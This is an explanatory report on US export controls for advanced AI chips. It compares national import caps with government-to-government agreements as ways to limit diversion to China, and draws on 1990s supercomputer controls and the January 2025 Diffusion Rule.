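# Government agreements or country caps: two ways to limit the diversion of AI chips

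## How US chip licensing works and how chips are diverted

The United States restricts sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China but allows them, on easier terms, to most other countries. A chip exported lawfully to a buyer in a third country can still end up serving a Chinese firm if someone ships it onward or a data center rents it out. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a user or country that was not allowed to buy it. One way to limit diversion is to cap how much computing power each country may import, or how much each buyer may order before US officials review the sale. The other is an agreement with the buyer's government, which promises to stop smuggling and align its export controls with American ones. In return, that country's companies can buy more chips.

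### What the controls cover, and why

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs vast numbers of multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company NVIDIA, such as the H100 and the much faster GB300. AI companies install thousands of them in data centers.

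The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted these chips in October 2022. When it revised the controls a year later, BIS (2023) argued that the chips are critical to weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that China wants the AI models trained on them so that its military can surpass those of the United States and its allies. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 review by the auditing office of the US Congress, lists modeling nuclear explosions as one military use. The same chips also help with medical diagnosis, so the controls have to depend on who receives a chip and what it will be used for.

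### How an export license works

A license is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter, usually a chip company or a server maker, applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. The regulations call the final recipient abroad the "ultimate consignee". Under the rules in August 2026, an application for AI chips had to include a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications. BIS has 90 days to decide or to refer the matter to the President, and GAO describes successive levels of committees for cases on which the departments disagree.

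License requirements still apply after the first sale, including to reexporters, meaning anyone who ships a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If a distributor in Singapore sells American servers to a customer in Shenzhen, it needs a US license, even though neither company is American and the servers have already left the United States. Handing the servers to another company in the same country, which the regulations call a "transfer (in-country)," can also require a license.

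Many shipments need no license, depending on the chip, the destination and the nationality of the buyer's parent company. Even when a license requirement applies, a license exception sometimes allows the exporter to ship without applying, as long as the sale meets conditions set in advance. Exceptions save exporters and officials time, but officials may then have no application to review and no chance to ask about the buyer before the chips leave.

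When an exporter does have to apply for a license, the result depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the government denies the license unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overcome the presumption, while under a presumption of approval it grants the license unless there is enough evidence against doing so. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and a presumption of approval for most sales to the other countries where it required a license.

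The rules for China have since become less uniform. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved NVIDIA's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review when an exporter ships them from the United States to China or Macau. To qualify, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the recipient must screen remote users. The same chips still face a presumption of denial if a reseller sends them to China from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere. Indirect routes therefore still matter, even for chips that China can sometimes buy directly.

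### Why US rules reach chips made and resold abroad

NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to a server factory to a data center without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to such chips. GAO explains that the rule covers foreign-made items if their production used certain US technology or software, or a plant (or a major component of one) that is itself a direct product of such technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it rewrote other parts of the regulations in November 2026.

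US export rules apply to reexports from other countries, but BIS has limited means of enforcing them there. It cannot search a warehouse in another country on its own authority. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which imposes extra license requirements on anyone who wants to sell to it, but BIS first has to find out what the company did. The reexport may also be legal in the country where the reseller does business, in which case the local police and customs have little reason to investigate. Much of the case for involving the buyer's government comes from these limits.

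### Counting computing power

US rules count AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers' datasheets count it as two operations, hence the 2, and so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally just the speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second (teraFLOPS, for the usual kind of arithmetic). The bit length is the size of the larger of the two numbers multiplied. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, and the multiplication by bit length offsets this: 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

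The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800. Data center chips at or above it fall under the strictest control, and so do some slower chips that pack enough performance into a small area. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Only "dense" performance counts, not the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, where the hardware skips some of the zeros.

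For the standard H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 teraFLOPS at 8 bits. This sparse figure is twice the dense one, so the dense speed is 1,979 teraFLOPS, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800. The 16-bit figures give the same result. For the Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in GB300 systems, NVIDIA lists 15 petaFLOPS (15,000 teraFLOPS) of dense performance at 4 bits, and 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The same GPU reaches only 40,000 at 8 bits, so the 4-bit figure counts. NVIDIA's published figure for a full GB300 rack, 1,080 dense petaFLOPS across 72 GPUs, also works out to 15 petaFLOPS per GPU.

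The name "GB300" can be misleading because NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell Ultra "superchip" joins two of these GPUs to an ordinary processor. A count of superchips is therefore half the count of GPUs. The figure of 60,000 is for one GPU.

| Hardware | Dense speed (teraFLOPS) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 |
| GB300, one GPU | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |
| GB300 superchip, two GPUs | 30,000 | 4 | 120,000 |
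| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | 1,080,000 | 4 | 4,320,000 |

One GB300 GPU therefore equals about 3.8 H100s by TPP. This ratio is partly a legal convention and only partly a measure of usefulness. The GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 when both run at 8 bits, so someone who trains a model at 8 bits gets less from a GB300 than its TPP suggests. NVIDIA advertises a 7.5-fold gain by comparing the GB300's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed.

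### Three routes to restricted users

The simplest way to divert chips is to smuggle them. A company orders chips in a country where it may lawfully buy them. It, or someone it resells to, then ships them to China without a license, often with false statements about the contents or the final user. Each intermediary further separates the manufacturer from whoever ends up with the chips, and makes it easier for everyone earlier in the chain to say, truthfully or not, that they didn't know where the chips were going.

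A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. The sale is a problem because of who owns the buyer, even if the chips go where the paperwork said they would and stay there. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company, wherever it operates, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Diffusion Rule, which set national caps in January 2025, moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. Later in 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, a full year after that announcement, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)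 that it had not. To apply the requirement, a seller has to know who ultimately owns its customer, and a chain of holding companies can hide that.

With remote access, a Chinese firm rents computing power in a foreign data center and uses it over a network, so no chip changes hands. For most of the period since 2022, this was the most open of the three routes. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), attributes this to an advisory opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, which said that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. A data center could therefore rent computing power to a customer even if selling that customer the chips would have required a license. BIS narrowed its position in November 2026 with *Addressing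 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a license above a set volume of computing power. BIS also made assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster describes those assertions as contestable.

Each route requires different measures. Customs officers can find smuggled chips by inspecting shipments, but they will find nothing wrong with a properly declared shipment to a Chinese-owned subsidiary, and they have nothing to inspect when a customer rents computing power remotely. The useful evidence is in ownership records for subsidiaries and in the data center's customer list for remote access. A government that gets much better at catching smugglers might not affect the other two routes, or might even push business toward them.

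### Two limits called a "cap"

Writers on chip controls use the word "cap" for two different limits. A national cap limits the total computing power that buyers in one country may import over a set period. A review-free threshold is the quantity that a single buyer may receive without a license. The two are easy to confuse because the Bureau of Industry and Security put both in the Diffusion Rule and stated both in total processing performance (TPP).

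The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold through *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, which let an exporter send up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year directly to one ultimate consignee without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s or 450 GB300 GPUs. The exception did not cover transfers to another company in the same country.

Orders under the threshold did not count toward the national cap. Ten unrelated companies in one country could each have received 1,700 H100s in a year, 17,000 in all, without using any of the country's allowance. Ten companies secretly under one owner could have tried to do the same. Many chips could therefore enter a country through small orders even under a tight national cap, and an argument that "the cap" was too low or too high is unclear unless the writer says which limit they mean.

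The two also differ in what they would do about diversion. A national cap bounds the worst case. However many chips leak out of a country, the number cannot exceed what came in, and the same ceiling limits how many are there to rent. But it does nothing to separate honest buyers from dishonest ones, and once the cap binds it turns both away. The threshold decides which orders officials look at. Lowering it puts more buyers through review, at the price of more paperwork and delay for legitimate ones, and it need not reduce the total that a country may import. (The limit of one half on H200 sales to China is something else again, since it governs direct sales to the restricted country and not sales to third countries.)

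### Agreements between governments

A government-to-government agreement is a commitment by a buyer's government to the United States on matters such as smuggling, export controls and data center security. A license puts conditions on companies, while an agreement also involves the buyer's government, the only party with local police, customs officers and courts. The agreement might require that government to make unlicensed reexport a crime under its own law, or to let US officials carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item's location and use match those stated in the license or by the buyer.

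BIS had already tied market access for chipmaking equipment to a foreign government's conduct. GAO describes a 2024 license exception, Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters send certain equipment without a license to countries whose governments have adopted equivalent controls on the same items. It is easy to check whether a government has passed such controls into law, but much harder to verify that it is keeping a promise to prevent smuggling, because a government that finds no smuggled chips may have stopped the trade or may not have looked very hard.

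A government agreement can be used with or without a country cap. The Diffusion Rule combined the two by offering a higher national cap to governments that signed an agreement.

### Three tests

A government agreement or country cap can be judged by three tests. The first is whether it reduces the number of chips smuggled into China without a license. The second is whether it prevents other diversion, meaning purchases by Chinese-owned subsidiaries and the rental of computing power by firms that could not buy the chips, even though renting moves no chips. The third is whether the United States learns from it where exported chips are and who uses them.

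Knowledge needs a separate test from prevention because a policy can achieve one without the other. A national cap could shrink the supply available to smugglers without showing where any chip went. A reporting duty could show officials exactly where chips are, but it wouldn't stop any smuggling, at least until someone acted on the reports. The other two results are also harder to judge without some idea of how many chips go missing, because a fall in detected smuggling could mean either less smuggling or better concealment. The national caps of January 2025 produced no results to judge because BIS never enforced them, so people can only argue about what the caps would have done.

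## Country tiers and end-use agreements before 2025

In the 1990s the United States sorted countries into tiers and set how powerful a computer buyers in each tier could get without a license. Since the early Cold War, it has also made agreements with other governments about where exported goods end up. Officials ran both policies for years, so there is a record of how they worked, which the caps of January 2025 lack.

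### Import certificates

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a review for the US Congress, describes how CoCom's members kept a common list of controlled goods and could stop one another's exports. These controls dealt with direct sales to the Soviet bloc but not with goods that reached it through a friendly country.

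For those, CoCom countries used two documents. Suppose a West German company wanted to buy an American machine tool. It first asked its government for an import certificate, and promised in return to bring the machine into West Germany and not to send it elsewhere without that government's permission. It passed the certificate to the American exporter, who filed it with the license application. Once the machine arrived, the West German authorities could issue a delivery verification, which went back to the exporter as proof that the shipment had entered the country.

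The certificate gave the buyer's government its own reason to act, because a West German company that shipped the machine on to East Germany had broken a promise to its own government as well as an American rule. The delivery verification was weaker because it only proved that the goods had crossed a border once, and a reseller could still move them a month later. It is hard to say how much diversion the system prevented, since the companies it deterred left no record.

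CoCom broke up in 1994, when its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each licensing decision to the exporting country's government, so a member may sell what another has refused to sell.

### The supercomputer accord with Japan

CoCom's controls covered Communist countries, but a supercomputer could also help India or Pakistan design nuclear weapons. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made most of the world's supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries.

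The White House described revised terms in Fitzwater's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991). They applied to any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Sales to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern required strict safeguards against misuse. The two governments would also consult each other before each of these exports, so neither country's manufacturers could quietly take an order that the other government had refused.

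The buyer agreed to the safeguards by signing a security plan, which the buyer's government sometimes certified too. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the American version in use after 2006. The buyer could not resell, move or upgrade the computer without US permission, and had to keep two years of usage logs and admit American inspectors at short notice. Nobody could use the machine remotely unless BIS agreed.

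Officials enforced few of these terms in practice. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that Commerce Department staff said they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. The staff considered compliance with the plans ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

The two governments disagreed over the accord's threshold. In 1993 the United States unilaterally raised it to 2,000 million operations per second. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. In 1995 the United States wanted a much higher figure. Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* (1995), an opinion article against the change, quotes a State Department memo that proposed ending the accord unless Japan accepted a suitable level. American companies complained that Japan was stalling to protect its own manufacturers. The two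 governments settled that December, according to Odessey's *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead* (1995), but American officials would not say whether Japan had adopted the new US policy.

The accord seems to have limited supply from elsewhere. Two of the three Japanese companies that competed with American manufacturers told GAO in 1998 that they had sold no high-performance computers to countries such as China and Russia, and the third supplied figures that GAO could not use. GAO's analysis suggested that those countries could not readily buy such machines without restrictions from other foreign sources. The accord probably benefited from being between sellers, each of which had a commercial reason to watch the other, whereas a buyer's government has no such reason to watch its own companies.

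### Country tiers

The policy Washington had wanted Japan to accept took effect in January 1996. It rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which, like total processing performance (TPP), describes theoretical peak speed. The Clinton administration placed each country in one of four tiers, based partly on how well its government enforced export controls and how likely diversion seemed.

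| Tier | Examples | Computers available without a license in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Any |
| 2 | South America, Southeast Asia | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users, 2,000 for military or weapons-related users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Essentially none |

These limits applied to each machine, so the tiers did not cap how much computing power a country could buy in total. A university in China could buy one computer of 6,000 MTOPS or fifty of them, and the regulations treated every purchase the same way. The tiers were more like the review-free threshold of January 2025, except that the later threshold added up everything one buyer received in a year.

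The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997. Exporters now had to decide whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian, and GAO noted that this could be hard in China without information that only the US government had. Exporters also had to report the end user of each computer above 2,000 MTOPS. One company named a single reseller as the end user although it sold through several, and another listed the use of some of its computers as "resale."

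A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory soon obtained 17 computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in the case and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems reportedly sold a computer without a license to a Chinese military weapons research institute in Changsha, which returned it to the United States in November 1997.

### Advance notice and post-shipment checks

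Congress responded with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. Before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. If any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to verify every such computer after shipment, licensed or not.

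GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and required a license for 101. Commerce approved 16 of these license applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the 101 buyers had already received American computers without a license before the act. Commerce considered this a trivial share of earlier sales, but GAO took it as evidence that the agencies were identifying suspect buyers through the notices. GAO also found that some exporters withdrew an application and instead shipped a computer of less than 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a license.

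Exporters shipped 390 of these computers to tier 3 countries in the act's first year, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent. It checked 103 of the 199 outside China, including 11 of 20 in the United Arab Emirates, but only 1 of the 191 in China. Commerce complained that the checks took agents away from investigations, and warned that as computers became cheaper and faster, it would soon be impossible to visit them all.

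For a typical check, two American agents or a commercial officer from the embassy visited the site. They looked for the machine's serial number, asked who had remote access and noted anything that didn't fit the stated purpose. Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. Another check, still unfinished, uncovered two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user. When the visits happened, they worked as a way to find out whether a machine had physically gone missing, but they revealed much less about what it was doing. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO in 1998 that a computer's use was easy to conceal and that the visiting officials, who had no computer-specific training, could not determine it.

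Three close allies, Britain, France and Germany, carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results instead of admitting American inspectors. German officials said that they did not enforce US reexport rules on American computers that had arrived without a license, and that exporters were responsible for knowing those rules. So even in tier 1, the United States could not assume that local authorities would stop an onward sale.

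### How quickly the thresholds aged

The 1996 thresholds rested largely on a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman and two colleagues, which predicted that computers of about 7,000 MTOPS would be too widespread to control by 1997. GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this. Yet the thresholds did not last. The level at which a civilian buyer in tier 3 needed a license rose five times in six years, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount:

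| Announced | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This amounts to a doubling about every 15 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many ordinary office computers would have needed a license under the 1996 rule. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) nevertheless called for a more thorough analysis of how the final increase would affect national security.

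The threshold for mandatory inspections stayed at 2,000 MTOPS for two years, regardless of changes to the licensing levels, until Congress allowed it to rise in October 1999. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them on computers that the United States no longer controlled.

Engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on one problem, so a threshold for single machines was flawed no matter how far it was raised. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, at a time when a single machine needed a license above 28,000 MTOPS. GAO, which had criticized the 1996 relaxation for its lack of evidence, now said that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

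### Getting inspectors into China

Commerce had checked only one computer in China, largely because the Chinese government would not allow the visits. In June 1998 the Commerce Department and China's trade ministry reached a non-binding understanding that permitted some visits. China refused checks on earlier shipments, citing sovereignty, so the understanding did not cover the 105 computers that had arrived in the preceding months. Another 82 arrived afterward without the Chinese end-user certificate that the understanding called for. Commerce had not told exporters to obtain one, and its rule requiring the certificate took effect only in February 1999.

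The visits did become more frequent. In 2000 or early 2001, while Norman Mineta was secretary, the Commerce Department announced a milestone in its checks in China, most of them on high-performance computers, and said it was working with the Chinese ministry to complete the rest. But by early 2002, Chinese authorities were again refusing access to some advanced machines.

The two governments tried again in April 2004, exchanging letters known as the End-Use Visit Understanding. According to the official summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), the letters set out procedures for visits and a way to consult when problems came up. The American side openly linked the understanding to trade, saying it would allow more high-technology exports to China. According to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), Under Secretary of Commerce Kenneth Juster told reporters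 that October that inspectors were meeting no resistance and had so far found no diversion. His bureau had made about 600 visits worldwide in the past fiscal year, and he promised more flexible licensing to countries that gave it access.

This cooperation did not last. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, recalled in Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the Chinese ministry routinely restricted the checks and sometimes gave inspectors only half a day. By October 2022, China had allowed no checks for more than two years, a period that overlapped with its pandemic border restrictions.

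BIS then attached a penalty to delay. The 2004 understanding had set out how to conduct a visit but included no penalty for refusing one. Under the new policy, if a foreign government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS generally starts adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After 60 more days, the company goes on the stricter Entity List. The law firm Wiley describes these steps in *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). China's reopening after the pandemic may account for some of the increase, but most of it probably came from the threat to Chinese companies.

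### AI chip licensing spreads beyond China

The AI chip controls of October 2022 were aimed at China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the license requirement to other countries, using three lists it already kept for other purposes: countries of concern for national security, countries of concern for missile technology, and countries under a US arms embargo. It exempted countries that also appeared on its lists of close partners. Chip exports to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam now needed licenses, while exports to Singapore and Malaysia did not, unless the buyer's parent company was from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

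Buyers in the newly covered countries could usually expect approval, and the rule set no limit on quantity. But officials now saw an application before the chips shipped. This also gave the US government bargaining power, because a foreign government that wanted a large data center now needed US consent.

The United Arab Emirates was the first important case. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose ties to China had worried American officials. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement was between the two companies, which wrote it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It bound both companies to comply with US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The New York Times reported that G42 had also agreed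 to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) counts the deal among the few early decisions the Biden administration had made about AI exports beyond China. People in the industry also gave Winter-Levy a commercial reason for the deal, to establish American technology in emerging markets before Chinese companies did.

Unlike a government-to-government agreement, the arrangement placed the obligations on companies. If G42 broke a promise, Microsoft would have a claim under the contract, although Microsoft was also G42's investor and supplier. The US government could refuse further licenses. As far as the companies' public description shows, the Emirati government had not agreed to police anyone. The agreement also did not cover other buyers in the Emirates, so it did not constrain smugglers there who had no connection to either company.

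### Applying the computer record to AI chips

The Stanford study listed features that make a computer hard to control, including small size, large numbers and sales through resellers. It suggested that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. AI chips are hard to control by all of these measures. A supercomputer of the 1980s filled a room and needed its manufacturer's engineers, whereas a smuggler can put a server with eight H100s on a pallet and sell it to anyone with a suitable rack. The Commerce Department could not visit even half of 390 computers in a year, and the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a single buyer receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

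The comparison makes the job look somewhat harder than it is. Those 1,700 chips would fit in a little over 200 servers, perhaps all in one building, and an inspector could count them in one visit. Large data centers are also hard to hide. The 1990s are a better guide to small orders through distributors than to large data centers. Commerce found its two missing computers in that kind of small sale.

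Clustering matters even more for AI than it did for weapons design, because developers routinely train large models on thousands of chips. A limit on the computing power of each chip would still let a buyer assemble as many chips as it could pay for. Limiting the total computing power that each buyer or country receives avoids this problem, but the limit would also become outdated. As chips get faster, a fixed total in TPP allows fewer of them, and companies will press for a higher one, as computer makers did throughout the 1990s.

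None of these cases tested a cap on a whole country's imports, and in none did a buyer's government agree to catch smugglers in return for a larger supply of computers. The understandings with China were mainly about letting American inspectors in, and China's willingness to do even that depended on what its companies stood to lose if it refused.

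## January 2025: a rule with national caps and an agreement that doubled them

The Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set the national caps and offered higher ones. It appeared on January 15, 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS told its officials not to enforce it.

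### Why BIS wanted to limit sales to friendly countries

Earlier chip controls rested on a judgment that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the armed forces of a country such as China. The Diffusion Rule addressed large numbers of chips in other countries. BIS expected that by 2030 leading AI developers would build clusters of chips many times larger than any in existence. It wanted the clusters capable of training the most advanced models to stay in countries where it saw little risk of diversion or misuse. It argued that such models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

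BIS also gave diversion as a reason, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where the controls did not apply. A worldwide license requirement would let officials examine risky sales and give them "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. But BIS did not want to set the limits too low, because it thought that foreign companies might find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need to build large data centers abroad to keep their lead.

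A cap meant to prevent smuggling has to be much lower than one meant to prevent frontier training. BIS believed that buyers in a country with 50,000 H100s could develop models, but not the most advanced ones. If 5,000 of those chips were diverted to a Chinese developer, it could still do a great deal with them.

### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted the world into three groups, which lawyers and commentators soon called tiers.

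| Common name | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No license for companies based there, after a one-time certification |
| Tier 2 | All other countries, including India, Malaysia, Poland and Saudi Arabia | License required above the review-free threshold, up to a national cap |
| Tier 3 | Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

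BIS chose the Tier 1 countries because their governments had taken measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain how it applied these tests to particular countries. BIS placed 17 of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. That looks low, because Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* defines Tier 2 as every country outside the other two tiers, which includes about 150 UN members.

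The White House announced that "no restrictions" applied to sales to the 18 allies and partners, which was a slight exaggeration. A buyer there had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1, or rent them to such companies to train the most advanced models. The Tier 1 exception also depended on where a company had its headquarters, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, could not use it.

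### The national cap and how BIS would count

Each Tier 2 country had a cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country, so India could import no more under the cap than Malta could. BIS would presume approval for license applications until a country reached its cap, and would then switch to a policy of denial.

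Only chips that BIS had licensed drew on the cap. Several kinds of sale did not count:

- orders under the review-free threshold
- chips for validated end users
- chips that a private company would build into servers or store in a warehouse before shipping them to a customer
- powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as some gaming cards
- anything exported before 2025

The "national cap" therefore applied only to large orders by companies that BIS had not validated. This was partly deliberate. BIS wrote that the caps would limit diversion and also encourage companies to apply for validated status, which came with security and reporting duties. A company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed could seek that status, and BIS would learn more about the company in the process.

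The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to count chips against each country's cap using the purchase orders in license applications. Exporters also had to file separately for each capped country and state the order's total processing performance. Licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four. These requirements made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allowance for chips it might never buy. BIS kept the filing requirements even after it gave up on enforcing the caps.

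BIS left partly unclear how it would count chips against the cap. It described the cap as a limit on the "installed base," from which it would subtract chips that companies had lost, broken, moved or resold. But it also planned to track progress by adding up all the TPP it had licensed since the start of 2025, a total that can only rise. It did not explain how it would learn of an ordinary licensed buyer's losses.

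Subtracting lost and resold chips would also have made the cap less effective against diversion. If a company had moved 5,000 chips out of a country and BIS had subtracted them from the total, buyers there could have imported 5,000 more. The cap would have limited how many licensed chips the country held at one time, but not how many could pass through it.

It was also unclear whether cancelled sales counted toward the allowance. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the tally as chips exported, but the regulation counted chips licensed. Under the regulation, an approved order might have used up part of the allowance even if the buyer later cancelled it.

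The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised to publish running totals of the computing power it licensed for export, and its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes a "Country Allocation Dashboard" with each country's cap and the total processing performance (TPP) licensed to date. The document is dated January 15, 2025, and the count started on January 1, so the dashboard covered at most two weeks of licensing. Even an up-to-date dashboard would have shown only how much room remained under each cap, not how many chips a country had, because it left out validated companies, small orders and everything that had arrived before 2025.

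### The review-free threshold

The regulation limited how many advanced GPUs each buyer could receive per year without a license, counting shipments from all sellers together. The White House wrote that "chip orders" of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs would need no license. Read literally, that would have let a company place any number of such orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the parent company that ultimately owned the chips as the buyer, so subsidiaries had to share one allowance. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a notice to exporters on labeling these license-free shipments in export filings, also gives the limit per end user and calendar year.

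A buyer therefore gained nothing by splitting one large order into several small ones, as long as everyone told the truth. The regulation was more vulnerable to buyers who only appeared to be separate, such as companies with a secret common owner or independent companies that all planned to sell to the same smuggler. The allowance also renewed every January, so a company could lawfully have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later.

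The rule had some protection against this. Sellers could not use the exception for sales through distributors. Before shipping, a seller needed a certificate from the buyer that it had not used up its allowance, and had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. A seller could not know what its customer had bought elsewhere, but BIS would have certificates from every seller and could compare them. However, the certificate had a gap: under BIS's explanation of the rule, the buyer had to confirm that the new order would not take it over the limit, but under the regulation's wording, it only had to confirm that it had not already reached the limit.

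If a company based in Tier 1 owned chips that another company would operate, it could count them against the operator's allowance instead of its own. An American firm that leased servers to ten customers could apparently have used ten allowances.

### Two routes for validated companies

A validated end user is a company that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a license for each order, in return for accepting security and reporting duties. BIS opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into universal and national versions.

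Universal status was for companies based in Tier 1, such as the large American cloud providers. One approval covered data centers everywhere outside Tier 3. The company could place no more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one country outside Tier 1, and no more than 25 percent in all of those countries together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s could have put up to 140,000 of them in Malaysia and up to 500,000 across all Tier 2 countries. Because the limits were percentages, they would have risen as the company added computing power.

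National status was open to companies based anywhere outside Tier 3, and covered one country at a time. The limit on what each company could have installed there rose every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Limit (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

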